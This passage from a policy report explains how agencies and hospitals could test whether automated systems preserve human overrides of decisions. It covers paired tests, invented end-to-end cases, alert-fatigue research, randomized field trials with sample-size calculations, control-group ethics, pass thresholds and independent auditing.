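Someone has to decide beforehand which details matter, based on the reason for the override. Irene's ruling covers one employer's wages, so the employer's name matters. In Dana's case, the collector's name doesn't matter because selling a debt doesn't change who borrowed the money. The people who wrote the matching rules shouldn't make these decisions alone, since they would probably repeat any mistaken assumptions in the rules.

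Changing one detail at a time makes a failure easy to explain, but in real cases several details often change at once. When Northgate bought the husband's debt, the supplier, account number and balance all changed. A rule that handles each change alone may fail when all three occur together, so the tester should also test all eight combinations of changed and unchanged fields.

The tests should include close lookalikes too. If the system blocks Dana's own card debt, for instance, the matching is too loose.

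Testers can only include changes they have thought of, so whenever appeal records show that an override lapsed without justification, the agency should turn that case into a new test pair.

### Following invented cases through the whole process

Even a perfect replay would not have protected Curtis Amos, whose coverage a TennCare worker wrongly ended in August 2023. To test the whole process, the agency could invent a claimant, record an override for her, and send the wages it rejected through the real employer feed. Testers would then check whether the software's decision matched the override, whether the fraud team's copy of the data included the override, whether her payment arrived, and what the agency wrote to her.

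Undercover investigators have used a similar method to look for fraud. For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), they invented 20 applicants and applied for subsidised health insurance in their names through the federal marketplace, some through its website and some through brokers. Four of the applicants sought cover for the end of 2024 and again for 2025, so the test covered more than one decision about the same person. All four got subsidised cover for 2024. By September 2025, 18 of the 20 had subsidised cover for 2025.

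In two of the 2024 applications, the brokers' software correctly flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified, but the brokers then phoned the marketplace's call centre and got the applications through anyway. A test of the software alone would have recorded a success. The marketplace also told one applicant that it had confirmed their income from submitted documents, although the investigators had sent none.

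GAO tested whether false claims are accepted, while Irene's agency would test whether correct rulings stay in force, but the two tests have similar limits. GAO warns that its results cannot be generalised to all enrollees. If Irene's agency ran 20 invented cases and none failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, even assuming the invented cases behaved like real ones. They might not if, for instance, every test claimant had a number beginning with 99 and a contractor's software filtered those numbers out.

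Such tests also involve real payments. The government was paying insurers more than $10,000 a month for GAO's 18 fictitious enrollees. An agency testing its own process could arrange in advance to get the money back.

Invented cases can also test staff. The EDPS paper describes Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray screening and immediately tells operators whether they spotted them. Irene's agency could put invented files in its officers' queues, some with only the old evidence and some with a real recovery. This would show whether officers read the earlier ruling and notice when something has changed.

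### Repeated alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied a related problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and other risks. When a doctor overrides a warning and prescribes the drug anyway, the next prescription can trigger the same warning as if nobody had considered it. Overriding a warning is different from reversing a decision about a person, because the warning is only advice.

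Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023, an average of 11 per patient with at least one alert. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was recorded.

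The study suggests that the hospital could suppress many of these alerts, but also that treating every override as a careful decision would be risky. Doctors there said informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. They chose "Allergy information not correct" for only 0.4% of overrides, so the recorded reasons would rarely prompt anyone to correct the patient's allergy list.

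Other studies confirm that some overrides are mistakes. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides that assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

Repeating alerts may also make clinicians less likely to accept them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For a typical clinician, about 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats about the same patient within a year. For each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. The study was observational, so something else about those clinicians or their patients may explain the link.

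A repeated alert can still be useful. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Prescribers accepted 96.1% of alerts for patients who had never had such a drug. They accepted 25.1% for patients who had been prescribed one within the previous 409 days, and 70.8% after a longer gap.

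The study recommends that the software check earlier prescriptions before it shows an alert. But suppressing every alert within 409 days would also remove the one in four that prescribers accepted. The 409-day cutoff came from the same data, so another hospital might find a different one.

*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) suggests waiting longer before repeating a postponed alert, or showing it at most two or three times per visit. But a simple cap could hide a warning that has become relevant because the patient's condition has changed. Masud and colleagues give the example of kidney failure that develops after a patient has already taken a drug. A hospital could test its system with two versions of this case. The earlier override should hold if a different doctor prescribes the same drug, but the alert should return if the patient's kidneys have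 failed.

### Running a field trial

The earlier tests can't show how claimants, officers and contractors will respond to a new rule. To find out, the agency could randomly assign people who win appeals either to ordinary processing or to a persistence rule that blocks any refusal conflicting with an override until an officer records what has changed.

Hospitals have run trials like this inside their records systems. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023), the software randomly assigned patients with acute kidney injury to two groups. It showed alerts about drugs that might need reconsidering for one group and only logged them for the other, which received usual care. The agency could similarly log what its new rule would have done for people in the ordinary group.

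The number of people needed depends on how often overrides lapse. If the recurrence rate is *a* under ordinary processing and *b* under the new rule, each group needs about 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)² people. The 7.85 assumes the conventional 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and 80% chance of detecting a real one.

For a fall from 10% to 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group, and trials need to be much larger when lapses are rarer.

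| Rate under ordinary processing | Rate under the new rule | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 150 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

The starting rate in the last row is roughly the rate at which the FTC found that deleted items had reappeared on people's credit reports. If a fifth of claimants leave the benefit before their next review, the agency needs to recruit about 540 people per group to end up with 430.

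The two groups may also be hard to keep separate. An officer who gets used to checking earlier rulings under the new rule may start doing the same for the ordinary group, which would hide some of the rule's benefit. The agency could avoid this by assigning whole offices to one group or the other, but people handled by the same office tend to get similar results, so the test would need more people. With 50 people per office and even a weak correlation of 0.02 between their results, each group would need about 850 people.

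At Irene's agency, each person's next decision is a year away. A trial in nursing homes would be much faster, because a repeat notice can arrive within days of a successful appeal. Medicare could randomly assign patients who win their appeals to the proposed 14-day gap or the current rules, and have most of the results within weeks of enrolling the last patient.

The trial should record unjustified lapses separately from the total number of repeated refusals, because a rule that froze every override would cut repeated refusals to zero but keep paying people who no longer qualify. Reviewers who don't know which group a person was in should therefore check the repeated refusals and a random sample of cases where the benefit continued.

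### The ethics of the control group

If all the repeated refusals in the example are wrong, about 43 of the 430 people under ordinary processing will wrongly lose their benefit, compared with about 22 under the new rule. The agency could argue that everyone already faces the higher risk and that nobody knows whether the rule works. That is a reasonable defence if the rule might delay payments or cause other mistakes.

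It is a poor defence in Irene's case, because the agency has her employer's letter and doesn't need an experiment to know it should stop counting those wages. The agency should apply such corrections to everyone and test only rules whose value is uncertain, such as how much evidence an officer should need before departing from a ruling on how well someone can walk.

The law also limits what the agency can test. An American agency couldn't randomly exempt people from the medical improvement standard, and a credit bureau couldn't skip certification for half of its returning debts.

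The agency can avoid much of the harm by having a separate team check every repeated refusal before it takes effect. The person keeps the benefit during the check, and the refusal still counts in the results. The team should check refusals in both groups, and ordinary officers shouldn't know which cases it will check, or they may take less care. With around 65 repeated refusals across both groups, the extra work would be modest.

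The agency could also introduce the rule office by office in a random order. Everyone eventually gets its protection, and offices that are still waiting serve as the control group. The agency would have to compare offices over the same months, so that a model update halfway through isn't mistaken for an effect of the rule.

### What should count as a pass

The agency should set a separate limit for each kind of mistake. If it used an average, a system that never reopened a case and one that lost every override could both score 50% on the paired tests. These limits are one possible starting point.

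| Mistake | Limit | What meeting it shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system repeats a reversed decision in a replay | None in 300 cases | The rate is below about 1% |
| The system loses an override after an irrelevant change | None in 300 cases | The rate is below about 1% |
| The system keeps an override after a relevant change | At most 8 in 300 cases | The rate is below about 5% |
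| An invented case goes wrong anywhere in the process | None, with a repeat test after any repair | Too few cases to estimate a rate |

The third limit is looser because a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful payment. A bank screening customers against sanctions lists might make it the stricter of the two limits instead.

Live results also need separate error rates for people whose circumstances have changed and people whose circumstances have not. Suppose the agency checks 300 people with overrides and finds that 20 have had a relevant change, such as a new job. If the system missed 10 of those changes, it kept 3% of all overrides too long, but it failed to reopen half of those it should have. The second figure shows that the system is close to keeping overrides regardless of what changes.

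### Who should run the tests

The team that maintains the system should run the replay and paired tests, because it can run them before each release. Someone outside that team should choose the cases and keep some of them secret. Otherwise, a contractor could make the software pass the known cases without fixing the underlying fault. The agency's contracts should also give it access to a test copy of the system and to earlier versions, so it can identify which change caused a failure.

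An outside auditor should run the whole-process tests, because the agency's own staff may recognise invented claimants or know which offices to avoid. The EDPS paper recommends regular external audits of human oversight. It also describes a proposal to rotate auditors so they don't become too close to the organisations they check.

Auditors should also look at what officers do with reopened cases. The EDPS paper cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses domestic violence risk. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time. If officers at Irene's agency approve nearly every refusal the software proposes, sending her case to an officer gives her little protection.

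The agency should publish the results of each test, including the number of cases and the failures. The EDPS paper calls for standard measures of how well human oversight works, and the share of overrides that survive the next decision would be a useful one. If an update fails the replay test, a regulator could require the agency to keep the old version running until the developers have fixed the fault.
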